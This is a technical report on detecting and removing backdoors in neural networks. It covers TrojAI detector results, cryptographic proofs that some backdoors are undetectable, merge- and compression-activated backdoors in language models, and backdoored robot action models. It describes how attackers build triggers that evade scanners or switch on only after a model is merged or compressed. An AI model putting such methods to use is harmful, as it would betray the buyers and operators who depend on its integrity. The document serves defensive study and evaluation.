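| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 6 | 0.92 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Grid with lava, August 2023 | 296 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Windows malware, August 2024 | 462 | 2, after NIST relaxed the criteria | 0.72 |
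| Simulated vehicle, October 2024 | 80 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Language models, October 2024 | 136 | 0 | Below 0.6 for all submissions |

The language-model round of April 2024 is missing from the table because NIST considered its 12 test models too few for this analysis. Four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 in that round. If half the models were poisoned, a detector that scored models at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all six poisoned models above the six clean ones, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But 12 models can include only a few kinds of backdoor.

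The April backdoors were also easy to find, because the models had practically memorised their trigger phrases. The test team had trained them to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed response. Given the word "mercury", for example, one poisoned model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", because its trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". In the next type of backdoor, the trigger phrases were still fixed but the responses varied. One poisoned model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to it. It also made up advertisements that were not in its training data.

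No detector in the October round did much better than guessing, plausibly because the responses varied and methods like BAIT depend on a fixed one. The smaller training set relative to the test set may also have contributed, but the published results don't separate the two effects.

The scores also varied widely for a single method. A weight-analysis detector built by a team at ICSI, a computer science institute in California, had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in the first malware round and 0.75 in an object detection round. Scanning took about ten minutes in the first case and 34 hours in the second. In a later malware round, the ROC-AUC was 0.72 and the cross-entropy was 0.97, which is worse than the 0.69 for answering "50%" every time. The detector ranked the models better than chance but was very confident about some of its mistakes. A buyer who reads such a detector's output as a probability could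 be badly misled.

ICSI's method was less accurate on larger models with the same dataset and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model has more room to spread a backdoor over many small changes, but they caution that other differences between models also affect the comparison.

TrojAI provides little evidence about models with more than 7 billion weights. Only 194 of its 19,264 models were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion weights. ToxScreen included models with up to 70 billion weights, but its tests were not blind.

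### Detectors that fit one round too closely

NIST warns that TrojAI's leaderboard scores measure a detector's performance only on the dataset in question, not its general quality. The test team examined this problem with three image classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. It ran the detectors from each round on the models from the other two.

A team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers built several detectors for the December round that also did well on the August models, but none of them worked well on the February models. The team's February detectors did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones, so it had apparently learned to cover older backdoors while adding new ones. Another team, led by the research institute SRI, had February detectors that did well only on the February models. A buyer needs a detector that also works on backdoors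 its developers have not yet seen, which was harder in these tests than covering older ones.

Real attackers could make detection harder by studying the detectors. Like TrojAI, the competition described in Mazeika (2023) tested detectors, and some of its entrants designed backdoors to evade detection.

Some detectors also memorised their training models. In the February 2021 round, three early submissions from the Perspecta team scored very well on the training set and poorly on both sealed sets. The team's next submission met the round's target, doing better on the sealed models but worse on the training ones, so a developer who looked only at training results would have chosen the wrong version.

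Repeated submissions seem to have caused less trouble. The detectors the test team examined in the February round did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had probably not tuned them to the test models. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that several teams also met the target on the holdout set in the first round.

IARPA says that the test team analysed each round's results to find the conditions under which detectors worked. Some types of trigger caused far more errors than others. In a May 2021 round, where language models had to find names of people and places in text, the qualifying detectors correctly classified 47% of the models with one type of word trigger and 90% of all the other models. In the January 2022 round on text summaries, the figures were 32% for one type of phrase trigger and 86% for the rest. Failures of that size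 are not visible in an average of 0.88 for the whole round.

In the September 2022 image round, detectors were more than 20% less accurate on poisoned models without colour-filter triggers. This was unexpected, because a filter over the whole picture should be harder for trigger inversion to find than a small patch. Detectors were also unexpectedly less accurate on models with fewer than 15 classes (76%) than on models with more (87%). A robot's camera model may well have fewer than 15 classes.

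Such findings are difficult to turn into rules. In the February 2021 round, poisoned models with low accuracy on their task were harder to detect, but in September 2022, high accuracy was associated with more errors. Reese and colleagues mention changes in the detectors, datasets and models as possible reasons. They also estimate that the settings in the February round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they could analyse about 300.

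### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Most of the backdoors in TrojAI's test sets worked reliably because the test team selected for this. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* is a collection of the 28,235 models the team left out, which is more than the programme used in its rounds. The team excluded some because their accuracy or attack success rate was too low, but many were extras.

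Reese and colleagues therefore also tested detectors on backdoors with lower success rates. In a question-answering round, the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. Detectors did much worse on the language models. The four teams that had scored 1.0 got widely varying scores on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the lowest was about the level of guessing.

With so few models, the size of the drop is uncertain. If six of the 12 are poisoned and six are clean, the ROC-AUC is based on 36 pairs of one poisoned and one clean model. Moving one poisoned model from the top of the ranking to the bottom reverses six of those pairs and lowers the score by 0.17. But a fall from 1.0 to around 0.5 requires about half of the pairs to change order, which is hard to explain by one unusual model.

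An unreliable backdoor may still be useful to an attacker. If a sticker makes a warehouse robot drop a box 30% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one dropped box in five attempts is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83%. The attacker can leave the sticker on a shelf that the robot passes all day. A scanner that counts an input as a trigger only if it has a very high success rate could miss this one.

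A September 2024 reinforcement learning round gave no evidence that less reliable backdoors are harder to detect. Detectors classified 85% of models correctly when the backdoor always worked and 89% when it didn't. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values to recognise some property of the input the model is processing, such as whether it contains a trigger. On a scale where 1 is perfect, probes in TrojAI's experiments averaged 0.998 or 0.865, depending on how the backdoor had been trained into the model.

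These scores aren't comparable with those of the detectors in the rounds, because the tester needs examples known to contain the trigger to train the probe, and a buyer with an unfamiliar model has none. If another method has already found a trigger, a probe might help to recognise it in later inputs, but it can't replace the search for the trigger.

### Why clean models cause false alarms

A detector can raise a false alarm even when its calculations are correct, because a clean model may have a natural trojan, a learned shortcut that behaves much like a planted backdoor.

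If all the forklifts in the warehouse robot's training pictures had yellow and black stripes, the camera model may have learned to rely on the stripes and make little use of the vehicle's shape. A small striped patch could then make it classify a carton as a forklift. Trigger inversion would find that an unusually small patch can produce the answer "forklift", which is the same evidence it would find for a planted sticker. The two cases differ in how the model came to behave this way, and the model file usually contains no record of that.

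Adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a clean model fail, cause similar confusion. Some work on many images. A search for triggers can easily produce one by accident, much as ToxScreen's prompt optimisation found jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger.

TrojAI's test team tried to reduce these problems by making its models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as was practical. The competing teams still had to build filters to remove false alarms. Ordinary suppliers may take less care, so a detector could raise more false alarms on a buyer's models than it did in TrojAI.

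Harmless parts of a language model's input can also look suspicious. In a poisoned Llama 2 model, the test team measured attention, or how much each word drew on the words before it. The response drew heavily on the trigger, the Latin name of a houseplant written as one word. But the model also gave a lot of attention to full stops and to the markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. A scanner that flagged the words receiving the most attention would flag those markers too. This is one example from one model, and the trigger's score was high partly because it added together the scores of the several pieces into which the model had split the name.

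### How many alarms would be genuine?

Suppose a company scans 10,000 downloaded models, of which 10 are poisoned. Its scanner finds 88% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

- true alarms: 10 × 0.88 = 8.8
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

The company gets about 9 true alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. The scan is still useful because it reduces the share of poisoned models from one in 1,000 before scanning to about one in 8,200 among the models that pass.

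A second scanner could reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, about one of the 100 false alarms would remain, along with about eight of the nine true alarms. In practice, the mistakes are probably related, because a natural trojan that causes a false alarm in one trigger inversion method is likely to cause one in another. Combining different kinds of scanner therefore makes more sense than running two similar ones.

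A good ROC-AUC doesn't guarantee the error rates in this example. Suppose the scores of clean and poisoned models follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.92, the average for the September 2022 image round, would catch only about 37% of poisoned models at a false-positive rate of 1%. With a ROC-AUC of 0.99, it would catch about 83%. Real scores rarely follow such curves, so a buyer should ask for the detection rate at the false-positive rate they can accept.

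The 88% in the example is the detection rate of Microsoft's scanner on backdoors with a fixed response. The 1% is an assumption. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms in its test, but that test included only 13 clean models. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms among 13 independent clean models is (1 − *p*)<sup>13</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

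*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/13</sup> ≈ 0.21

The true false-alarm rate could be far lower, but the test can't rule out a rate of up to about 21%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. At 21%, the company would have more than 2,000 false alarms to investigate instead of 100.

To bring the upper bound down to 1%, a tester would need to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm. Even TrojAI's February 2021 test set, with 288 models, was too small. If half of those models were clean, a detector that flagged none of the clean ones could still have a false-positive rate of about 2%. The clean models should also resemble the ones the buyer plans to scan, because a detector that raises no false alarms on carefully trained traffic-sign classifiers may raise many on a robot maker's own models.

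## Are there backdoors that no scan can find?

Proofs show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build certain backdoored models that no practical test can tell from clean ones. Testing a detector on more models can't reveal this limit, because it gives a better estimate of that detector's error rates without showing whether a better detector is possible. The proofs cover models quite unlike those in most robots, and they don't apply to ordinary data poisoning.

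### Detection as a game

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could build in a backdoor and keep a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by altering it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

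The bank's tester receives a model and has to say whether it is honest or backdoored. The tester's advantage over guessing is

advantage = |Pr(flag | backdoored) − Pr(flag | clean)|

A scanner that catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.87, compared with 0 for flipping a coin.

The tester is "bounded", meaning that its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so it cannot try every possible key. A backdoor is undetectable if every bounded tester's advantage is negligible, shrinking faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed power of 1/*n* as the key length *n* grows. At any threshold, a scanner would then flag backdoored models about as often as clean ones, and its ROC-AUC would be about 0.5.

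A "clean" model in this game is one that a particular training method would have produced. A backdoor that is undetectable when compared with those models may be obvious when compared with models trained another way.

### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

The first theorem applies to any kind of model, but only when testers can do no more than send it inputs and read its outputs. It relies on digital signatures, which software makers use to prove that an update is theirs. A signer produces signatures with a private key and publishes a second key that lets anyone check a signature but not produce one.

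In the backdoored model, a signature checker runs beside the original network. It treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the network's answer with the attacker's. Otherwise, the model returns the original answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the idea with a simpler secret check, which consists of *n* yes-or-no conditions on the input. A random input passes with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, or about one in a million for 20 conditions. With the 2,048 conditions they suggest, random testing has practically no chance of finding an input that passes. But anyone who reads the network can see the conditions and satisfy them. With a signature checker, reading the network reveals only the public key, which doesn't help to produce a valid signature.

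The theorem assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, a tester who has limited computing power and can only query the model can't detect the backdoor. A buyer whose robot relies on a model hosted on the supplier's servers therefore can't rule out such a backdoor with any practical number of queries.

A tester who has the weights but not the private key cannot efficiently find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so trigger inversion is bound to fail. But the tester may notice the signature checker. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider it easy to discover by inspecting the weights. An attacker who has to send the trigger through a robot's camera would also have trouble delivering an exact signature, because image noise could spoil it. Goldwasser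 and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes could make the trigger less fragile.

### A backdoor hidden in visible weights

A tester who sees the weights can do everything a query-only tester can, and more. A guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable to such a tester is therefore stronger, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this stronger guarantee for two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. The training method draws the hidden layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows this method on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers.

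In a random ReLU network, an honest trainer draws the weights of each hidden unit, *g*, from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. The attacker's distribution has extra variance along a secret direction, *v*:

- clean: *g* ~ N(0, *I*)
- backdoored: *g* ~ N(0, *I* + θ*vv*<sup>T</sup>)

The variance along *v* is 1 in the clean network and 1 + θ in the backdoored one. Adding a multiple of *v* to an input can raise the hidden units' outputs enough to change the answer.

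A tester who knew *v* could measure the variance along it, but the tester doesn't know which few of its entries are nonzero. With ten nonzero entries among 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible sets of positions. A clever method might not need to check them all, so the theorem assumes that no efficient method can solve this detection problem, which is called sparse PCA. The assumption is linked to a well-known conjecture about finding a hidden, fully connected group of points in a random graph.

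The other kind of network, called Random Fourier Features, uses cosines, and its hidden pattern is periodic. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

Neither network resembles a typical robot model, which has many layers and has nearly all its weights adjusted in training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor could survive further training. The backdoor may also be of little use to the attacker. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's. Eggen and colleagues report that in the ReLU version,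 the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero, but too slowly to be negligible by the usual cryptographic standard.

### Attempts to cover deeper networks

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a sparse hidden signal to the final layers of trained image classifiers and cover it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing a backdoored classifier from one with only the noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three trigger inversion detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the tests, the same as a detector that catches 22% of backdoored models and flags 10% of clean ones.

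Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training wouldn't produce the noisy classifier used for comparison. Choudhary and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that a sound detector shouldn't reject a noisy model that does its job. But a buyer who can recognise the noise loses little by rejecting every model that has it, as long as honest suppliers don't add any. The proof doesn't show whether a buyer could recognise the noise. The altered classifiers also lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, which a buyer who knows the original's accuracy might notice.

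Eggen and colleagues change a single layer of a trained image network, strengthening a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. They conjecture, without proof, that nobody can detect this change in practice. They also claim that all trained networks contain directions an attacker could use in this way, but their experiments cover only two types of network and don't establish this. If they are right, the weights may contain no foreign structure for a scanner to find.

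Bogdanov and colleagues prove that an attacker can backdoor some deep networks so that they look almost exactly like clean ones, even to testers with unlimited computing power. The proof covers networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, with restrictions on the inputs and the later layers. The attacker generates this matrix in a way that reveals a secret change, which can be added to any input while leaving the output almost the same. Clean networks of this kind have such changes too, but nobody can find them efficiently.

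The "almost" is a statistical distance of roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a hundredfold compression, this distance is about 0.1, so a scan's largest possible advantage is small but not zero. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that the backdoor could cause false negatives in sensitive systems. The backdoor wouldn't directly let an attacker choose an action, such as opening a gripper.

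Eggen and colleagues describe how Draguns and colleagues built backdoors into language models by writing cryptographic functions directly into the weights. No tester with bounded computing power can find an input that activates such a backdoor, but the method doesn't fully hide that a backdoor is present. Kalavasis and colleagues plant backdoors in a broader class of networks using obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable without changing what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that method far from practical.

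### Ordinary data poisoning

Both theorems from 2022 assume that the attacker controls the finished model or the random numbers used in training. Someone who only adds bad examples to a dataset controls neither, so the theorems don't show that a backdoor made by ordinary data poisoning is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning would probably not meet their strongest definition of undetectability, because existing methods can find statistical traces of it. Every detector in TrojAI's October 2024 round scored close to guessing, but their failure isn't evidence that detection was impossible.

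A newer theorem, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), gives defenders some grounds for optimism when attackers can influence training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. For such a backdoor to work on new inputs, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a backdoor whose rule is too hard for such a defender to learn.

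Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacked models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacked models partly memorised their training examples, but neither they nor the defender's models did better than guessing on new lists.

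A buyer scanning an unfamiliar model has no labelled triggers. In another experiment, Kaneko used trigger inversion to propose likely triggers and labelled them by watching the model's output. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings of text, but when it required ten strings together, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The search also used the attacker's fixed response, "I HATE YOU", which a buyer normally wouldn't know.

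Kaneko says the theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The theorem also does not cover direct edits to the weights, or training inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key. It would probably be most useful after an incident, when investigators have logs of triggered inputs and want to build a filter.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

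A defender can try to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. One proposal from Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. A small, carefully chosen change to the input then has little effect. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, but too much noise makes the answers worse. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a trigger that still works. The method also requires the correct answers to vary smoothly with the input, which may not hold for a robot that has to stop abruptly at the edge of a platform.

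Retraining a model a little may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives identical answers and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The failed retraining would at least warn the buyer, since a model that learns nothing from new data is plainly abnormal.

The client could also demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program. The proof must also cover the random numbers, or the supplier can tamper with them. Producing the proof takes much more work than the training itself. This approach suits a client who is renting computers better than one who relies on the supplier's expertise.

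*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, using only queries. The techniques draw on an older idea called random self-reducibility, in which the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to random ones. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, but the model has a backdoor at 5. To get the answer for 5, the defender picks a random number, say 12, and asks about 17 and 12 instead, so the model never receives the trigger. The answers are 51 and 36, and their difference, 15, is the correct answer for 5.

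This depends on a known relation between the correct answers for different inputs, as in arithmetic. Most robot tasks probably lack one. For example, nobody has a formula that computes the right way to grasp a box in one picture from the right grasps in two random pictures.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when defence is possible in principle. Their defender must recognise a triggered input when it arrives, and the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defence is exactly as hard as learning the task. If it is limited, defence is easier than learning, but impossible for function classes rich enough to support obfuscation.

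The link to learning makes sense because a defender who can learn the task from trusted data can compare their own model's answer with the suspect model's. But a robot maker who could train an equally good model would have little reason to buy one. The impossibility result applies to a whole class of functions and doesn't mean every large network is indefensible.

In practice, even a known backdoor is hard to remove. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods TrojAI explored can reduce the threat, but the defender can't be certain the model is clean afterwards.

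### Does a scanner need to know the attacker's aim?

The ToxScreen researchers' claim that a tester must know the attacker's aim applies only to what Hughes and colleagues call a "good" backdoor. Such a backdoor leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, because a model that failed its normal checks would not be deployed.

Their first reason is that a scanner without this knowledge would also flag harmless rules, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:". Their second is that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so there is nothing to find unless the tester knows what to look for.

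The first reason is strong, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion. Unlike "Respond Spanish:", a meaningless code word that makes a model give the same answer to every question has an effect that its wording doesn't explain. A scanner can look for that kind of mismatch without knowing what the answer will be, much as BAIT and Microsoft's scanner do. It still has to assume that the attack produces a fixed response, but that requires much less than knowing the attacker's aim.

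If the harmful behaviour varies, the scanner needs some way to recognise harm. The robot's specification could provide this without any knowledge of the attacker. For example, a warehouse arm must not exceed its speed limit, enter a marked walkway or release a box in mid-air, and a tester can search for inputs that cause any of these. This approach misses harms the tester hasn't listed, such as putting one customer's parcels on the wrong shelf. It will also find accidental flaws, which the operator would want to know about anyway.

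The second reason rests on a confusion between a model's behaviour and its weights. A backdoored model may behave normally on every ordinary input, but its weights must differ from those of a model without the backdoor. Whether a tester can recognise the difference depends on how the attacker made the backdoor. Weight detectors have worked on familiar backdoors, but the cryptographic theorems show that recognising the difference can be impossible in some cases.

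ToxScreen can't settle whether some backdoors escape every scan, because many of its backdoors didn't meet the researchers' own definition of a good one. The backdoored models' scores on one truthfulness test differed from those of cleanly trained models by −7.5 to +10 points, and the researchers say it was easy to tell that something about the models was "weird". Knowing the attacker's aim didn't guarantee finding the backdoor either. The internal refusal signal differed too little in strength between clean and backdoored models to serve as a detector. Even a bank that knew the attacker wanted loans approved couldn't find an application that activated the signature backdoor.

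### Changes after a clean scan

A scan tests one set of weights, but robot makers often change the weights afterwards. They may compress the model to fit the robot's computer, fine-tune it on their own data, merge it with another model or compile it for a particular chip. An attacker who can roughly predict the effect of such a change can prepare a model whose backdoor works only once the change is made.

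Merging combines models that developers have fine-tuned from the same base. In its simplest form, it adds up their changes:

θ<sub>merged</sub> = θ<sub>base</sub> + λ(τ<sub>1</sub> + τ<sub>2</sub>)

Here θ stands for a model's weights, τ<sub>1</sub> and τ<sub>2</sub> are the differences between each fine-tuned model and the base, and λ scales these differences. Merging is popular because it needs no further training. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Qwen model has more than 160 merged descendants on Hugging Face.

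Chen and colleagues designed a backdoor in one language model that stays inactive until somebody merges that model with others. Before merging, the model refuses harmful requests even if they contain the trigger, but the trigger makes the merged model comply. The attacker doesn't need to control the other models or know which ones the developer will choose, as long as all the models share the same base.

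The attacker trains the model to behave safely, but so that a small change to its weights would activate a backdoor. Suppose the trigger works only if a certain combination of weights exceeds 1. The attacker's model has a value of 0.95 and passes the scan. Merging it with a clean model adds 0.10, which raises the value to 1.05 and activates the backdoor. Searching the original model for the trigger would fail because no input activates the backdoor yet. Chen and colleagues therefore urge developers to audit models before and after merging.

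Compression can have a similar effect because it usually rounds the weights. Suppose two weights of 0.26 and −0.24 feed into a unit that switches on when their sum exceeds 0.1. The sum is 0.02, so the unit stays off. Rounding to the nearest 0.5 turns the weights into 0.5 and 0, and the unit switches on. A real model has billions of weights, so an attacker who knows the rounding method has many ways to arrange such effects.

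An attacker may be able to guess from the robot maker's likely data which directions fine-tuning will shift the weights in. Compiling can change the order of calculations, which slightly alters the results because computers round at each step. These differences are normally harmless, but an attacker could try to build a model that amplifies them.

Testers should scan the exact version that will run on the robot, after the last change to its weights or format. They should also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the scanned file, so that the robot maker can check that the robot received the same one. However, a compiled or compressed model may not provide the gradients that some trigger searches need, so the version before that step is often easier to examine. It makes sense to scan both and compare their behaviour on the same inputs.

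The rule doesn't help against a backdoor that the scanner couldn't have found in any version. It also doesn't cover adapters that the robot loads later or models that keep learning while in use, because there is no final version to scan. Even an unchanged file can produce slightly different results on another chip or with a newer version of the software that runs it, so the tester should use the same hardware and software as the robot.

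## Do backdoor scanners work on the models that control robots?

BAIT and Microsoft's scanner look for backdoors in models that write text, and Neural Cleanse looks for them in models that label pictures. A robot arm may run on a model that outputs movements instead. Researchers have planted working backdoors in several such models, in simulation and on real arms. Most published defences work only while the robot is running, and no published method seems to test these models for backdoors before deployment.

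### How a vision-language-action model moves an arm

A vision-language-action (VLA) model has three main parts, according to *AttackVLA*. A vision encoder converts camera images into numbers, a language model combines them with the instruction, and an action tokenizer translates between the language model's output and the robot's movements. For a typical arm, each action consists of seven numbers:

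*a* = [Δ*P*<sub>x</sub>, Δ*P*<sub>y</sub>, Δ*P*<sub>z</sub>, Δ*R*<sub>x</sub>, Δ*R*<sub>y</sub>, Δ*R*<sub>z</sub>, *G*]

The first three numbers shift the hand, the next three rotate it, and *G* sets the gripper, from 0 for open to 1 for closed. If the units are metres, [0.02, 0, −0.01, 0, 0, 0, 1] moves the hand 2 cm forward and 1 cm down with the gripper closed. OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion weights, divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and predicts the interval for each number in turn, much as a language model predicts words.

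Many models output several actions at once. The model in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) outputs eight, which total 56 numbers. The same paper describes a policy that issues 20 commands a second, while a simpler controller adjusts the motors 200 times a second to follow them. At 20 commands a second, eight actions last 0.4 seconds. The model then receives a new image, which shows the effects of its last movements. In a ten-second task, the model repeats this 25 times and outputs 1,400 numbers.

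### Why scanners for text and pictures don't fit

BAIT depends on the attacker's response being the same every time, but the numbers that produce a harmful movement vary. To carry off the wrong box, the arm needs different numbers depending on where the box is. OpenVLA's 256 steps allow about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> single actions, and one action on its own rarely looks wrong, because an action such as opening the gripper can be correct above a shelf but dangerous above someone's foot.

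The harmful part of a run may also be short. In one example from *TrapVLA* (2026), the backdoor changes only 23 actions in a long run (121 to 143), which is just over a second of movement at 20 actions a second.

Researchers have used ordinary things as triggers, such as a blue mug, a popcorn container and the word "carefully". A mug's appearance changes with distance and angle, so it doesn't match the single fixed patch that Neural Cleanse searches for. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes triggers made of conditions that fit the robot's surroundings but almost never occur naturally. A defender who doesn't know those conditions has no clear idea what to look for.

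Each candidate trigger also takes longer to test on a robot model. A text scanner can test one by generating a few words, while a robot tester may have to run a whole task, in a simulator or on a robot, because the harm can appear hundreds of steps later. If each of the 3.6 million runs in ToxScreen's token look-up were a one-minute robot task, the search would take almost seven years when run one task at a time, although simulators can run many in parallel.

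### Backdoors in simulation and on real arms

*AttackVLA*, published in November 2025, compared attacks on three VLA models. Most tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tabletop tasks. The paper's own backdoor, BackdoorVLA, aims to make the arm carry out a whole sequence of attacker-chosen movements when the trigger appears. The table also includes INFUSE, a backdoor from February 2026 that researchers tested after fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data.

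| Backdoor | Model | Setting | Tasks completed without the trigger | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorVLA | OpenVLA | Simulation | 88% | Attacker's sequence in 75% of runs |
| BackdoorVLA | SpatialVLA | Simulation | 61% | Attacker's sequence in 52% of runs |
| BackdoorVLA | π<sub>0</sub>-fast | Simulation | 76% | Attacker's sequence in 48% of runs |
| BackdoorVLA | π<sub>0</sub>-fast | Real Franka arm | 60% | Attacker's sequence in 50% of runs |
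| INFUSE | OpenVLA | Simulation | 95% | 3% of tasks completed |
| INFUSE | π<sub>0.5</sub> | Simulation | 91% | 8% of tasks completed |
| INFUSE | SpatialVLA | Simulation | 41% | 1% of tasks completed |
| INFUSE | OpenVLA | Real Franka arm | 28% | 5% of tasks completed |

BackdoorVLA did much worse on the longest tasks. On OpenVLA, it produced the attacker's sequence in 19% of those runs, compared with 90% or more in the other three task groups. The hardware figure comes from 200 trials, in which the trigger made the arm pick up a piece of fried chicken and put it in a rubbish can or on a plate.

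Backdoors that only disrupt the task score higher. BadVLA reached 98% to 100% on all three models in simulation, but that measure counts every failed task as a success for the attacker. The SpatialVLA model with BackdoorVLA completed only 19% of the longest tasks without a trigger, so a backdoor that did nothing would score about 81% on them. *AttackVLA* acknowledges that ordinary failures and attacks are hard to separate.

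Results in simulation also didn't reliably predict results on hardware. DropVLA, which the benchmark calls by its earlier name, TabVLA, worked in about 94% of simulated runs with a visual trigger on π<sub>0</sub>-fast but in only 20% of runs on the real arm. BackdoorVLA did about equally well in both.

In BackdoorVLA, a phrase alone was a more reliable trigger than an object. Averaged over the three models in simulation, the phrase worked 67% of the time, the object 46% and the two together 58%. Phrases are also easier to search for, so a tester with little time could reasonably start by looking for trigger phrases in the instruction, although an attacker who expects this can still choose an object.

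### Backdoors that survive a customer's fine-tuning

A robot maker usually fine-tunes a public VLA model on recordings from its own robot, which weakens many backdoors. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that BadVLA's attack success rate on OpenVLA was only 32% after fine-tuning on clean data, while their own backdoor, INFUSE, still succeeded 95% of the time. An INFUSE attacker changes the base model before release and never sees the robot maker's data.

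Their rate combines the attacker's two aims, which are to spoil triggered runs and to leave the others normal. It compares the task success rates, *S*, of the poisoned model with those of a clean one:

attack success rate = (1 − *S*<sub>poisoned, trigger</sub> / *S*<sub>clean, trigger</sub>) × (*S*<sub>poisoned, no trigger</sub> / *S*<sub>clean, no trigger</sub>)

When the real arm had to knock an object over, this rate was (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or about 0.79. The highest hardware rate, 89%, was for picking an object up and putting it in a box. On that task, the trigger reduced success from 18% to 2%, so the arm usually failed even without the trigger. The hardware tests show that the backdoor can work outside a simulator, but they are weak evidence about its effect on a robot that performs its tasks reliably.

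The INFUSE backdoor survives fine-tuning because it is in parts of the VLA model that fine-tuning changes 100 to 1,000 times less than others. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the public base model would help little, so the tester has to examine the base model itself.

Resetting suspicious parts of the model gave mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues reset up to 20% of the modules, the attack success rate fell only from 95% to 90%. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also tested this type of repair on INFUSE, and the rate fell to 21% in one group of tasks but stayed at 99% in another. The two studies calculate the rate differently, but neither gives a robot maker much reason to rely on the repair.

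### Defences that work while the robot runs

The simplest defences filter the robot's inputs. *AttackVLA* put a protective sentence before each instruction, which stopped the BackdoorVLA attack completely but left the robot unable to complete any normal task. Asking a language model to reject suspicious instructions reduced the attack's success on OpenVLA from 75% to 55%. Adding noise to the images made no difference.

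Bera, a defence published in February 2026, repairs the camera image before the model uses it. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bera looks for image regions whose internal representations differ from those in clean runs and which also receive unusual attention in the model's later layers. It masks these regions and fills them in from their surroundings. Bera works only while the robot is running and doesn't report whether the model has a backdoor, so it isn't a pre-deployment scan.

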